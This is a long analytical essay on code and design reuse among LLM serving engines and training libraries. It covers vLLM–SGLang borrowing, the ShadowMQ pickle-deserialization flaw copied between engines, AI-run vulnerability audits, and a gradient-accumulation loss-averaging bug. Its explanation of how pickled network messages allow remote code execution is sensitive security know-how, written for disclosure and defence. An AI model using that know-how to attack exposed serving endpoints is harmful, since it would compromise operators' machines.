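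The evidence of copied code is firmer. Oligo, a security company, found that a file in SGLang opening with the words "Adapted from vLLM" had brought a security flaw with it. SGLang also installed vLLM as a package and called parts of it, but its developers steadily reduced this reliance. The list of changes for a March 2025 release includes the clean-up of a vLLM import in the code for quantization, which stores a model's numbers in fewer bits. It also shows frequent updates to sgl-kernel, SGLang's own collection of GPU routines. The notes for version 0.4.6 record the removal of vLLM from sgl-kernel's tests as well.

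There is a good case that vLLM, in turn, borrowed part of its prefix-reuse design from SGLang. The GitHub user SageMoore (2024), in *Add Automatic Prefix Caching*, proposed the hash table to vLLM on 5 February 2024, 19 days after the SGLang announcement. Zhuohan Li, one of vLLM's original authors, approved it, and it became part of vLLM on 2 March. SageMoore's description doesn't credit SGLang, and vLLM's team already had its own plans for shared prefixes. But the team wrote in its documentation that its rule for removing blocks "effectively implements the exact policy as in RadixAttention", and SGLang's developers regarded vLLM's feature as a partial adoption of their method. Cody Hao Yu, who had co-written both original papers, later built the prefix caching in vLLM's redesigned engine, V1.

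vLLM's first version could slow the engine down when few prompts had anything in common, so its developers left it off by default, whereas SGLang had always had its version on. vLLM's team solved the problem in V1, where the feature reduced throughput by less than 1 per cent even when it found no matches, and turned it on by default. vLLM's user guide dates the V1 announcement to 27 January 2025, when users still had to select the new engine themselves. The idea therefore took six weeks to reach vLLM as an option and about a year to become available without a noticeable slowdown.

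When vLLM's developers announced V1, they named SGLang, LightLLM, TensorRT-LLM and two other engines as significant influences on its design, but they didn't say which parts came from which engine.

The origin of vLLM's overlapped scheduling is less clear. An engine's CPU has to choose each batch of requests and prepare its data, and in a poorly tuned engine this can take up to half the running time while the GPU sits idle. Overlapped scheduling prepares the next batch while the GPU is still working on the current one. SGLang gained this feature in December 2024. In *SGLang v0.4* (2024), LMSYS, the non-profit organisation that hosts the project, credited the idea to a research system called NanoFlow. vLLM's developers added a similar option between April and October 2025 and later made it the default. twitu's *V0 Sunset & the Distributed Serving Era*, an outsider's history of the vLLM code,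 traces that option to the vLLM team's own proposal for V1. The two teams may well have reached the idea separately or started from the same research.

vLLM's version also had a fault of its own. According to twitu, in releases 0.10.2 and 0.11.0 it could produce gibberish when the engine interrupted a request to free memory.

The two engines also share components that came from outside both projects. FlashInfer is a separate package of attention kernels, which SGLang used from the beginning. *FlashInfer* (2025) thanks developers of both SGLang and vLLM for helping to integrate it into serving engines. Both engines can also use FlashAttention 3, another set of kernels, and Mooncake, a storage system that helps them keep a large cache outside the GPU. LMSYS's *SGLang HiCache* (2025) describes SGLang's version of this cache, and vLLM (2026) describes vLLM's. An improvement to a shared component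 can reach both engines without either team studying the other's work. Some newer models keep a running summary of the text in place of separate keys and values. SemiAnalysis' *AgentX industry impact* reports that a FlashInfer feature allowed SGLang to reuse these summaries too, which raised throughput by 11 per cent in a test with agent tasks.

DeepSeek, the Chinese AI developer, took the most code at once. In April 2025, it wrote that its internal engine was based on a fork of vLLM from more than a year before, so its engineers must have made the fork within about seven months of the vLLM paper. DeepSeek built on the fork privately and said that vLLM had helped it train and deploy its own models faster. This is stronger evidence about competitors than the exchange between vLLM and SGLang, because the founders of those two projects had worked together.

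By then the fork had become hard to share. DeepSeek's engineers had adapted it heavily to their own models and tied it to their internal systems for managing clusters of machines, and they had too few people to maintain a public version. They decided instead to release separate components and contribute improvements to existing projects. One of their libraries, DeepGEMM, which speeds up matrix multiplication, was part of SGLang's build by the end of March 2025. A library with one well-defined task is much easier for another project to install than a whole engine.

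The developers of llm-d, a program that directs traffic among many running engines, do not keep a fork, so they can adopt new versions of vLLM or SGLang without merging them into a modified copy. According to *From Inference Engine to Inference Control Plane* (2026), they use vLLM's own releases for most purposes, and llm-d can also run on top of SGLang.

| What moved | From | To | Published | Adopted | Delay | Kind |
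|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paged cache | vLLM | SGLang | September 2023 | By January 2024 | At most 4 months | Borrowed design |
| Whole engine | vLLM | DeepSeek | September 2023 | By about April 2024 | At most 7 months | Copied code (fork) |
| Automatic prefix reuse, as an option | SGLang | vLLM | 17 January 2024 | 2 March 2024 | 45 days | Borrowed design, in part |
| Prefix reuse by default | SGLang | vLLM V1 | 17 January 2024 | 27 January 2025 | 12 months | Borrowed design, in part |
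| Overlapped scheduling | SGLang or earlier research | vLLM | 4 December 2024 (in SGLang) | April to October 2025 | 4 to 10 months | Similar design, borrowing not shown |
| Quantization code | vLLM | SGLang | Not known | Before March 2025 | Not known | Dependency, since reduced |
| File for passing messages | vLLM | SGLang | Not known | Not known | Not known | Copied code |
| Attention kernels | FlashInfer | SGLang and vLLM | Not known | SGLang by January 2024; vLLM by January 2025 | Not known | Dependency |

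The delays are approximate. vLLM's code was already public when its paper came out, so delays counted from September 2023 may be a little short. Counting from the SGLang paper's first appearance in December 2023 would add about a month to the 45 days. The table also omits ideas that rivals ignored, since these have no adoption date, so it can't give the typical delay for a new idea in this field.

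### Where the engines still differ

After more than two years of exchange, the two engines still match prompt prefixes differently. *Prefix caching*, a guide from Modular, which makes a third engine called MAX, lists the settings as of 2026. vLLM matches blocks of 16 tokens, SGLang matches single tokens by default, and MAX uses pages in multiples of 128 tokens. All three reuse prefixes by default.

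vLLM's developers have given reasons for preferring the hash table. Each block stands alone, so the engine can assign or free it without maintaining a tree. They can also include other information in the hash, such as an identifier for an image in the prompt or for a small add-on that customises the model. They have little to gain from changing. With blocks of 16, vLLM misses at most 15 tokens of a common opening, which is under 0.4 per cent of a 4,096-token prompt. Once they had adopted automatic reuse, most of the benefit was theirs, and a tree would have meant rebuilding the memory manager for the small remainder.

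SGLang may have a real advantage, however, in how it orders waiting requests. A user asked under SageMoore's proposal whether vLLM had an ordering rule like SGLang's, and the vLLM releases that Anwar and Keshvadi tested still served requests in order of arrival. Kwon and colleagues had chosen that order in 2023 so that no request would wait forever, a danger that SGLang's developers acknowledged in their own rule. The two teams seem to have weighed speed against fairness differently. This explanation fits what both teams wrote, but nobody on the vLLM side appears to have given it as the reason for not adopting SGLang's rule.

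Newer models may cause the two engines' designs to diverge further. vLLM's developers claimed that their removal rule matched RadixAttention only for models with full attention, in which every layer looks back at all the earlier tokens. In many recent models, some layers look back only a short distance or keep a condensed record, so a single prompt needs several kinds of cache. SGLang's developers adapted their tree to one such model, DeepSeek-V4, with a method called ShadowRadix (LMSYS, 2026). vLLM's developers instead changed the layout of their blocks. They now store all the kinds of cache for a block in one piece of memory rather than 92, which can save about a tenth of the space. The teams faced much the same problem in the same year, but each had to fit its solution into code it had been developing for years.

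## An insecure message format copied between serving engines

SGLang's developers took over a serious security flaw from vLLM when they adapted one of its files, as part of a wider exchange of code and designs between the two engines. Oligo Security found nearly the same flaw in six programs for running AI models and published the case in November 2025 under the name ShadowMQ. The flaw might have allowed an outsider who could reach one of these programs over a network to run any code on its machine. Oligo's researchers concluded that the flaw had spread because developers copied one another's work. The evidence is good for some of the six projects, but the developers of the others may have made the same mistake independently.

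### Why pickle is unsafe for network messages

A large serving engine runs as several processes, often on several machines, which constantly exchange messages. To send an object such as a batch of requests, a process has to turn it into a string of bytes (serialisation), and the receiving process has to rebuild the object from them (deserialisation). Python includes a module, pickle, that can do both for almost any Python object without the programmer having to describe its structure.

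Pickle is this flexible because a pickled message contains instructions as well as data. Python carries out these instructions while it rebuilds the object, as CERT/CC, which coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, explained in 2026. Anyone who controls the message can therefore control what the receiving program does. A message in JSON, a common text format, holds only values such as numbers, words and lists. An attacker can put false values in it, but loading it runs no code.

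Pickle poses little risk between trusted processes that nobody else can reach. The affected projects used it on network ports that accepted messages from anyone who could connect. They sent these messages with ZeroMQ, a popular messaging library. Its Python version, pyzmq, has a function called recv_pyobj that receives and unpickles a message in one step. Python's documentation for pickle warns against loading data from untrusted sources, but a programmer can call recv_pyobj without typing "pickle" and may not see the warning. The code works correctly in normal use, so ordinary tests would not reveal the problem.

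### How the projects repaired it

Oligo's researchers first noticed the function in 2024 in Llama Stack, Meta's software for building applications on its Llama models. They reported it, and Meta issued a fix that October. The researchers then looked for the same pattern in other projects.

| Project | CVE | Date | Repair | State in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Stack (Meta) | CVE-2024-50050 | October 2024 | JSON | Fixed |
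| vLLM | CVE-2025-30165 | May 2025 | New engine as the default | Old engine still flawed |
| TensorRT-LLM (NVIDIA) | CVE-2025-23254 | May 2025 | Message authentication | Fixed |
| MAX (Modular) | CVE-2025-60455 | June 2025 | msgpack | Fixed |
| SGLang | None for this flaw | Not known | Incomplete | Partly fixed |
| Sarathi-Serve (Microsoft) | None | Not known | None | Not fixed |

Meta's and Modular's developers removed the cause by replacing pickle. Like JSON, msgpack is a format for plain data, but it is binary and more compact, which suits an engine that sends many messages. The drawback is that programmers have to convert complicated objects into plain data themselves, which pickle had done for them.

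NVIDIA's developers checked the sender instead. They used an HMAC, a short code that the sender calculates from the message and a secret key. The receiver makes the same calculation and rejects the message if the codes differ. This keeps out senders without the key and leaves the messages' contents unchanged, but it does not make pickle itself safe. An attacker who had taken over one process with the key could still send harmful messages to the rest.

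vLLM's developers left the flawed code as it was and made their redesigned engine, V1, the default. The news site The Hacker News therefore listed the flaw in 2025 as avoided but "not fixed", since anyone who still ran the old engine was exposed. V1 encodes its messages with msgpack, although vLLM's documentation for version 0.10.1 still lists pickle as an option for custom objects in the same module. That does not mean an outsider could reach it.

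Replacing the engine protected vLLM's own users but did little for anyone who had copied the old code. SGLang's developers had no small patch to copy into their file, so they had to write their own fix or adopt a different design.

It is hard to say how dangerous the flaw was in practice. Security teams usually rate flaws from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), where 9 or more is critical. The Hacker News gave two scores for Meta's flaw, 6.3 and 9.3. It gave 8.8 for TensorRT-LLM, whereas Oligo quoted 9.3. Scores vary partly because raters make different assumptions about how easily an attacker can reach the flawed code, which in practice depends on the user's network. Outsiders are much less able to attack a company that keeps these ports behind a firewall.

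Oligo also has a commercial interest in the answer, since it sells software that detects such attacks, and its report ends by describing that software. It counted thousands of ZeroMQ ports open to the internet and said some clearly belonged to serving engines in production. But many other kinds of program use ZeroMQ, and Oligo did not say how many of the ports belonged to serving engines. The flaws themselves are not in doubt, since Meta, NVIDIA, Modular and vLLM's developers all acted on the reports.

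### SGLang's repeated flaws in 2026

SGLang's developers were still dealing with pickle in the summer of 2026. On 5 November 2025, in the same month as Oligo's report, they had added a message broker for image and video generation that loaded pickled data from an open port. Orca Security, another security company, found the flaw on 4 February 2026. It found the same mistake in a component maintained by other SGLang developers, and counted more than 20 places in the code that loaded pickled data. Neither flaw affected a standard text-only installation, because users had to switch on the vulnerable features. Orca knew of no attacks.

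Orca and CERT/CC got no reply from SGLang's maintainers and published the flaws in March, when no official fix was available. By early April, CERT/CC could direct users to version 0.5.10, which fixed them. Antiproof, a separate group of researchers, had found the broker flaw independently and reported it on 10 March, a day before Orca published. Antiproof also reported three new flaws, two of which involved unsafe deserialisation. The new flaws still had no official patch when CERT/CC published them on 15 May.

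CERT/CC's *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026) reported another vulnerability in July, again in an optional feature and without a patch. OSV's *CVE-2026-14890* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, rates its severity 9.1. By then, SGLang's developers had begun replacing pickle with msgpack, and users could turn pickle off for messages between processes, but it was still on by default 21 months after Meta had removed it from Llama Stack.

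### Whether copying spread the flaw

The evidence of copying is strongest for SGLang, because a comment at the top of the flawed file credits vLLM. Oligo says that Modular's developers borrowed logic from both vLLM and SGLang, though it quotes no similar comment from their code. It does not trace vLLM's or NVIDIA's code back to Meta's, or say where Microsoft's researchers got their code.

The Hacker News was more cautious than Oligo about direct copying, which it reported in "at least a few cases". But it also described Meta's flaw as the root cause of the others, which Oligo's account does not establish. Oligo's researchers found Meta's flaw first, but the order of discovery doesn't show which developers wrote the flaw first.

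Developers in the remaining cases could have used the same function independently. The mistake is weak evidence of copying because it is easy to make. It takes one line of code and a popular library, and it causes no trouble until somebody attacks. SGLang's developers later made much the same mistake in several components, and nobody has traced those instances to another project.

Whoever wrote SGLang's flawed components may have followed older code in the same repository, as AI coding agents often do. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) reports that agents write vulnerable code more often when the existing code is insecure. When asked to explain their choices, the agents answered in 76.5 per cent of cases that they had followed another part of the code. Yet they identified the flaw they had introduced in 69.9 per cent of cases. Telling them to take care over security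 reduced the problem but did not end it. Nobody has shown that an agent wrote any of these components. But if agents imitate existing code, one copied flaw can lead to several new ones that a search for copied files would not connect to the original.

On this evidence, SGLang almost certainly acquired the flaw through copying, and MAX probably did too. The flaw in the other four projects can be explained without copying, because the function is convenient and developers commonly use it.

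### Fixes that do not reach copies

SGLang's slow repair fits a wider pattern. In *The Extent of Orphan Vulnerabilities from Code Reuse in Open Source Software* (2022), Reid, Jahanshahi and Mockus use the term "orphan vulnerability" for a flaw that remains in copied code after the original is fixed. They searched the World of Code archive for copies of a file from libpng, a library for handling PNG images. The library's developers had fixed a critical flaw in that file in August 2017. More than three years later, 63,441 projects still had an old version of the file and only 458 had a version known to be fixed.

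The problem was smaller than those two numbers suggest. Another 20,274 projects had changed the file in some other way, and when the researchers inspected ten of these, eight no longer had the flaw. A further 28,376 had deleted the file. Many of the projects with the old version were forks, duplicates or dormant, and excluding these left 1,457.

They then examined 88 of the 1,457, found that 82 still contained the flaw, and offered all 82 a patch. Within two weeks, seven maintainers had accepted it, one had moved to a newer libpng, two had declined, and the other 72 had not answered. Dependabot, GitHub's tool for warning about flawed dependencies, had not flagged the flaw in any of them, because it checks only the packages a project lists.

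Publicity seems to help fixes reach copied code. For Heartbleed, a notorious flaw that OpenSSL's developers fixed in 2014, the same search found 3,156 projects with a repaired file and 121 with a flawed one. All but eight of the 121 had been inactive since before the fix.

Reid, Rahkema and Walden (2023) repeated the exercise with 3,615 known flaws and found about 3.04 million flawed copies in some 719,000 projects. Developers had replaced 3.3 per cent of these copies with the repaired file, and 94.4 per cent had never changed. Repairs took 459 days on average, though half took less than 80. Even in popular projects, those with at least 100 stars, half of the flaws lasted more than three years.

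Most of these projects were tiny. The typical one had a single author, seven commits and no stars, and many of the copies are probably in programs that nobody runs. The researchers also counted every version of a file from before the fix, including some that may predate the flaw.

A more recent study, *File-Level Copying Is an Implicit Dependency in Open Source* (He, Mockus and colleagues, 2026), found a much higher repair rate. It traced 17,314 commits that had copied flawed files. The exact repaired file later appeared in the project in 47 per cent of cases, and somebody at least edited the flawed file in 84 per cent. The true repair rate lies between these figures, since developers can repair a file in their own way or edit it for unrelated reasons. The two studies probably differ partly because the 2026 study looked for the version just before each fix, while the 2023 study included all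 earlier versions. Developers who copied a recent version are more likely to be maintaining their project. Even in this more favourable sample, the median repair took 640 days.

Forks have the same trouble, even though Git preserves their link to the original. *Refactoring-Aware Patch Integration Across Structurally Divergent Java Forks* (2025) describes 364 pairs of diverged projects that researchers had compared, using a tool called PaReco, to find bug fixes that one project had made and the other lacked. He et al. cite a median delay of 27 weeks from this earlier work. But not every change a fork lacks is a bug fix. In an example from *MOVis* (2026), LinkedIn's fork of the data-streaming program Kafka lacked a change that only removed an unneeded method.

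### What a dependency would have changed

When projects use a library as a dependency, one new release can repair a flaw for everyone who upgrades. Copied code can take longer to repair, as happened with GDAL, a library for map data that contains a copy of the image library LibTIFF. GDAL's developers applied a LibTIFF security fix within three days, but a study by He and colleagues found that the fix still took at least 61 days to reach the 20,768 repositories that rely on GDAL. They argue that with an ordinary dependency, automatic tools would have proposed the update on the first day.

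Dependencies make repairs easier to find and apply, but a proposed update helps only the users who accept it, and many will still run old versions. Reid, Rahkema and Walden cite a study of more than 4,600 GitHub projects in which 81.5 per cent had outdated dependencies, and 69 per cent of the developers interviewed said they had not known that their dependencies were vulnerable.

In the ShadowMQ case, vLLM's users received the new engine when they upgraded, while SGLang's users had to wait for a separate fix. The Hacker News reported that the issue had also been addressed in pyzmq, the library that supplied the convenience function. But the broker that SGLang's developers added in November 2025 called pickle directly, so no change to pyzmq's function could have made it safe.

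### Using lineage to find related flaws

Copying does give auditors one advantage. Once somebody has confirmed a flaw in one project, auditors can use a record of where the code was copied to find other projects to check. *Tracing Vulnerable Code Lineage* (2021) started from one flawed version of a file in LZ4, a compression library, and found 36,284 projects that still contained it and 12,042 that had a repaired version. If all those developers had written their own compression code, an auditor would have had to examine each program separately.

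In *Did You Forkget It?*, Lefeuvre, Reux and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to forks. They took known flaws for which a database listed the commits that introduced and fixed them, and followed those commits through Software Heritage, an archive of public code and its history. A fork that contains the commit that introduced a flaw but not the one that fixed it may still have the flaw. Starting from 7,162 repositories, they found 2.2 million forks with suspect commits. The latest version of 1.7 million of these forks still lacked a fix.

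Most of the 1.7 million were personal copies with few or no users. The researchers narrowed the list to 195 cases in 41 popular, active forks and inspected each one. The fix was missing in 135 cases, or 69 per cent, though one fork accounted for 100 of the 195. Maintainers replied about 13 cases and confirmed nine. Sony's developers repaired their version of the Linux kernel for Xperia phones within days, but most of the maintainers who replied said they lacked the time or people to keep up.

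This kind of search depends on a shared history or an identical file, but SGLang's file was not part of a fork and may not have been identical to vLLM's. Only the comment at the top connected the two. Such comments are uncommon. He and colleagues found a recoverable source for only 4.25 per cent of copies. Tools that look for similar code can help with edited copies, and *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra* (2026) is about finding variants of known flaws in AI software.

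ShadowMQ is a mixed example of the value of tracing code lineage. Oligo's researchers found the flaws by scanning one engine after another for the same unsafe pattern, and traced the lineage afterwards. If they had looked only at projects that credited vLLM, they might have found SGLang's flaw but would probably have missed NVIDIA's. Lineage is most useful when the error is unusual or hard to recognise. When a flaw always involves the same function, searching for that function is simpler.

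Attackers can also trace which projects copied from which. A public fix in one project reveals the flaw in every copy that lacks it, and the risk is greater now that searching is easier. Bressers (2026), in *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*, discusses a search for security fixes that developers had made in a project's main code but left out of its released versions, and describes this kind of search as very hard in the past and very easy now.

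### AI-run audits

AI systems can now examine so much code that an auditor may not need to know where it came from. Anthropic's *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says the company's models found more than 29,000 possible flaws in major software projects over six months. On CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, the best models' scores rose from under 20 per cent at the start of 2025 to over 85 per cent in 2026. An AI agent could in principle find the flaw separately in vLLM and SGLang without knowing that one file came from the other.

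People still have to check the results. Anthropic's staff had reviewed only about 6,000 of the 29,000. In a pilot by GitHub and Microsoft, staff reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects (Wolf and Cochran, 2026, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*). Knowing a file's lineage could save some of this work. If a reviewer has confirmed a flaw in one file, identical copies need only a check on whether each program uses the flawed part.

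In *SoK*, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) compared ten years of public records with reports of what AI systems can do. The number of disclosed vulnerabilities more than doubled in 2026, and researchers reported several times as many severe flaws at least a decade old as before. But neither the time from report to fix nor the time from disclosure to attack had changed noticeably.

People who find a security flaw may have less time than before until someone else discovers it. They commonly give maintainers 90 days to release a fix before publishing the details, assuming that nobody else is likely to find the flaw in that time. Lbath and colleagues cite an older estimate that others rediscover only about 5.7 per cent of secretly held flaws in a year. Antiproof reported SGLang's broker flaw 34 days after Orca had found it. One case does not establish a new rate, but Lbath and colleagues also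 found that open-weight models, which attackers can run without anyone's permission, took months to roughly match the leading laboratories' systems at finding and confirming flaws independently.

Anthropic now offers free, regular scans to open-source projects whose maintainers sign up. This should help active projects such as the large serving engines, but it will do less for neglected copies, whose maintainers are the least likely to enrol or act on the findings.

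## A loss-averaging error in training libraries, and Hugging Face's shared model code

For several years, some widely used training libraries miscalculated the loss, a measure of a model's mistakes, when developers used a common memory-saving method called gradient accumulation. Oligo's researchers could find the pickle flaw by searching for one dangerous function, but that kind of search would not have found this error, because each line of the faulty code looked reasonable. The training runs also finished normally and produced working models. Somebody noticed the problem in 2021, but the libraries' developers did not start fixing it until October 2024, partly because Hugging Face, the company behind the model library Transformers, kept separate code for every model.

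### How gradient accumulation works

A training library gives the model a batch of texts and calculates the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts each next token. It then calculates the gradient, which describes how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, and an optimizer uses the gradient to adjust the weights. Large batches give steadier gradients, but the library has to keep intermediate results for every text until it has calculated the gradient, so a large batch can fill the GPU's memory.

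With gradient accumulation, the library splits the batch into parts. It calculates the gradient for the first part, discards the intermediate results, does the same for the next part, and adds the gradients together. It adjusts the weights only after the last part. This method saves memory but not time. Hugging Face's *Gradient accumulation* gives an example in which a batch of 32 texts is split into four parts of 8. Apart from tiny rounding differences, the result should be the same as if the library had processed all 32 texts at once.

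### The mistake in the average

A language model's loss is normally an average over tokens. Suppose a batch has G parts. Part g contains n_g tokens for the model to predict, not counting the padding that fills out shorter texts, and the losses on those tokens add up to S_g. The loss for the whole batch is then

true loss = (S₁ + … + S_G) ÷ (n₁ + … + n_G)

The faulty libraries first took the average within each part and then averaged those averages:

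faulty loss = (S₁/n₁ + … + S_G/n_G) ÷ G

The two formulas agree if all the parts have the same number of tokens. If one part has 10 tokens with an average loss of 3.0 and another has 90 tokens with an average loss of 1.0, the faulty loss is (3.0 + 1.0) ÷ 2 = 2.0, while the true loss is (30 + 90) ÷ 100 = 1.2. The gradient is wrong in the same way. Each token should have a weight of 1/100, but the faulty formula gives each token in the short part a weight of 1/20 and each token in the long part 1/180. When the library adjusts the model, it therefore gives a token in the short part nine times as much weight as one in the long part.

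The faulty loss can also be too low. If the 10 tokens have an average loss of 1.0 and the 90 tokens 3.0, the faulty loss is still 2.0, but the true one is 2.8. In general,

true loss − faulty loss = Cov(n, ℓ) ÷ mean(n)

where ℓ is a part's average loss and Cov is the covariance, which is negative if shorter parts tend to have higher losses. In the first example it is −40 and the mean length is 50, which gives the difference of −0.8.

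The swapped example contradicts *Bugs in LLM Training* (2024), in which Daniel and Michael Han wrote that the faulty loss is always higher. The Hans develop Unsloth, a library for fine-tuning (training an existing model further on new data). In their proof, every part has the same total loss, whatever its length, so the shorter part must have the higher loss per token. The faulty loss was higher in all their experiments, and this may well be typical, because a model has little context for the first few tokens of a text, and those tokens make up more of a short text than of a long one.

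### How much the error mattered

Daniel and Michael measured the effect by fine-tuning a model on batches of 16 texts. They ran each batch whole, then in parts of eight texts, then four, two and one. In each run they trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to a model whose own weights stay fixed. They then calculated the distance (the square root of the sum of squared differences) between each adapter's weights and those from the undivided run. It rose from 0.0196 to 0.0286 as the number of parts increased. They attributed 0.0068 of the distance to rounding and said that their fix reduced the distance by more than a factor of ten. These figures are hard to reconcile, because rounding errors of that size would leave about a quarter of the largest distance.

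Such distances don't show whether the resulting model was worse. A few days later Daniel Han, writing on Reddit as danielhanchen (2024), reported a significant penalty when he trained a LoRA adapter on Wikipedia text with accumulation. He called the problem much worse than he had first expected. Hugging Face's muellerzr (2024) compared four groups of 8 padded texts each with a full batch of 32 and found that ordinary fine-tuning did not seem affected. A user on the PyTorch forum got first-step losses of 4.095 and 4.098 from two ways of splitting the same batch, a difference of less than 0.1 per cent.

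The formula may explain why these results vary. The error is largest when each part is a single text and the texts differ greatly in length, which is common when people fine-tune on a small GPU. Parts of 8 texts differ less in relative length, so the error is smaller. It nearly disappears when developers pack texts into blocks of equal length, as they often do when training a model from scratch. Daniel and Michael's statement that the error harmed everyone's training was therefore probably too broad.

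### Was it an error at all?

Some users defended the old rule. In *Bugs in LLM Training*, a Hacker News discussion of the Unsloth post, the user xcodevn called it "a feature, not a bug" because it weighted every example equally, while the repaired version weighted every token equally. A developer might want to weight examples equally, for instance, to stop a few long documents from outweighing many short answers.

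Another user, oergiR, replied that using the token average maximises the probability of the training data, whereas the old rule fairly arbitrarily gives some texts more weight than others. Daniel Han pointed out that the libraries already weighted all tokens equally when they did not split the batch.

Weighting each text equally is a legitimate choice, and developers of reinforcement learning libraries still differ on how to compute a similar average. But the old rule weighted texts equally only when each part held one text. With 8 texts in a part, the library weighted tokens equally within the part and then weighted the parts equally, which users had not requested. A setting that exists to save memory shouldn't change the training objective, but someone who bought a larger GPU and put more texts in each part would have changed it without knowing.

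### Why the finding took three years to spread

Daniel and Michael credit the first discovery, in 2021, to someone they call only Zhaofeng. Several others worked out the cause before the repairs or independently of them. The PyTorch forum user found it after ruling out random settings and rounding, and explained it in *Gradient accumulation gives different results compared to full batch* using two texts, one of 7 tokens and one of 10. The chip maker Cerebras tells users in *Training with number of tokens loss scaling* to count tokens over the entire batch.

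The GitHub user Atry described the error exactly to Hugging Face's developers in *Sum loss instead of mean loss should be used if gradient accumulation*, probably in mid-2023. Atry's example had texts of 11 and 101 tokens. A model doesn't predict the first token of a text, so it made 10 predictions for one text and 100 for the other. Each predicted token in the shorter text had ten times the effect of one in the longer text.

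A maintainer agreed that the description was correct. But every model in Transformers calculated its own average loss from one part of the batch, without information about the others. Changing all the models to return a sum would have been "a big breaking change", because many users' programs expected an average. The maintainer also doubted that the difference would be large, and a reply pointed out that automatic tests already compared split and unsplit training. Another user later called the problem critical, but the discussion stopped and an automated message marked the report as stale.

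Such tests can easily miss the error. One in torchtune, PyTorch's fine-tuning library, used samples of equal length, the one case where the faulty formula is right. The developers seem to have noticed that the results differed when lengths varied, since they added the test specifically for samples of equal length.

People also had good reasons to trust the old rule. When a user of Hugging Face's forum asked why the library averaged gradients instead of adding them, the answer in *Gradient accumulation averages over gradient* was that the loss was already an average, so averaging again over the parts naturally extended that. This is correct when the parts are the same size. According to danielhanchen, a 2017 paper had shown that accumulation matches full batches in expectation, and people came to believe the two were exactly equivalent. Those who saw a gap could blame rounding until researchers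 used more precise numbers and the gap remained.

In October 2024 Benjamin Marie noticed the gap again and showed that training with accumulation gave a higher loss. Within about a week, Daniel and Michael published an explanation and a repaired version of Unsloth. A plot that anyone could reproduce and a fix in another library seem to have persuaded developers after Atry's correct description had failed to. By contrast, vLLM's developers took up automatic prefix reuse within weeks, and users could see the gain in a benchmark. Weighting the loss correctly doesn't speed anything up, and its benefit is hard to see without training the same model twice.

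### Repairs, and repairs to the repairs

Daniel and Michael announced their fix on 15 October 2024. The next day, Hugging Face's developers opened two linked changes. In the first, muellerzr altered the Trainer, Hugging Face's standard training program, to fetch all the parts of a batch in advance, count their tokens and pass the total to the loss function. Daniel Han reviewed this change, which became part of Transformers on 17 October. In the second, ArthurZucker (2024) reworked the models' loss code so that it could use the total.

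Some models and add-ons needed further work. On 2 November a contributor proposed a separate change for the Mistral model, whose code did not yet use the token count. LinkedIn's Liger-Kernel replaces parts of Transformers' models with faster GPU routines, so its developers had to adapt their own versions of the model code. They updated the Llama version on 31 October and those for other models on 5 November. AMD's developers added the Trainer change to their fork of Transformers on 26 November, 40 days after the original.

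The torchtune developers needed three attempts. The first, *Normalize CE loss by total number of (non-padding) tokens* (ebsmothers, 2024), added up the losses of all the parts and calculated the gradient once at the end. This gave the right average on one GPU, but the program had to keep the intermediate results of every part until the end, which defeated the purpose of accumulation. This was not obvious from the tests, because peak memory fell in one and rose only slightly in the other.

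The first fix also left the same averaging error in training across several GPUs. Each GPU divided by its own token count, and the library then combined the results. In one of ebsmothers's test runs, the first GPU had 144 tokens and the second had 419, so a token on the first counted almost three times as much as one on the second. The second fix, *Restore backward after each batch for grad accum* (2024), went back to calculating a gradient for each part and divided by the total token count, 563 in that run, only at the end.

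Even then, the gradients were too small. PyTorch's software for training on several GPUs had already divided them by the number of GPUs, as mirceamironenco (2024), in *Fix gradient scaling to account for world_size normalization*, discovered. With eight GPUs, they came out at about an eighth of their proper size. Yet the loss curves looked almost identical before and after the repair, because torchtune's users mostly train with a version of the Adam optimizer. Adam's step is approximately

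step = learning rate × m ÷ √v

where m is a running average of the gradient and v a running average of its square. If every gradient is multiplied by c, then m changes by c and √v by c as well, and the two cancel. Adam does not hide the original error in this way, because that error changes how much some tokens count relative to others.

| Library | Fault | Repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Unsloth | Averaged the parts' averages | 15 October 2024 |
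| Hugging Face's Trainer | Averaged the parts' averages | 17 October 2024 |
| torchtune | Averaged the parts' averages | 25 October 2024 |
| torchtune | Averaged the GPUs' averages; used too much memory | 31 October 2024 |
| Liger-Kernel | Model code did not fit the repaired Trainer | 31 October to 5 November 2024 |
| torchtune | Gradients too small by the number of GPUs | 9 January 2025 |
| torchtitan | Shrank earlier gradients repeatedly | 24 September 2025 |
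| DeepSpeed | Left part of a combined loss unscaled | Late August 2026 |

Hugging Face's repair also caused problems. A user of version 4.46.1 reported in *Bug in gradient accumulation training_step in huggingface Trainer?* that the displayed loss was far too high with gradient accumulation. The new token count could also be on a different GPU from the loss, which stopped the program until *Fix num_items_in_batch not being an integer* corrected it. A year after the repair, a developer found that the research program MrT5 no longer ran with current versions of Transformers. The repair had added an argument to the Trainer, and MrT5 passed its arguments by position, so they were all off by one.

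The Trainer still uses the old rule, dividing by the number of parts, if a user supplies a loss function that does not accept the token count. Newer libraries may avoid the problem from the start. Together AI's *Gradient accumulation* describes a method that weights each part by its share of the batch's tokens.

### Related faults in 2025 and 2026

The later faults in the table are different mistakes in the same kind of calculation. torchtitan, PyTorch's library for training large models, can split a model's layers among several GPUs and pass each part of a batch through them in small pieces, a method called pipeline parallelism. jdinalt (2025) found that after each part, torchtitan divided the whole accumulated gradient by the number of pieces, when it should have divided only the newest part's gradient. In jdinalt's test settings, which had ten parts of four pieces each, torchtitan divided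 the last part's gradient by 4 once and the first part's by 4 ten times, or by more than a million in total. The early parts of each batch therefore had almost no influence on training.

Reviewers then pointed out the same code in torchtitan's validation program and in an example, and jdinalt found one more copy. This fits what Jebnoun and colleagues found about developers copying code within a single machine-learning project. Nous Research, an AI developer, keeps a fork of torchtitan, and the repair did not appear there until 13 February 2026, nearly five months after the original repair.

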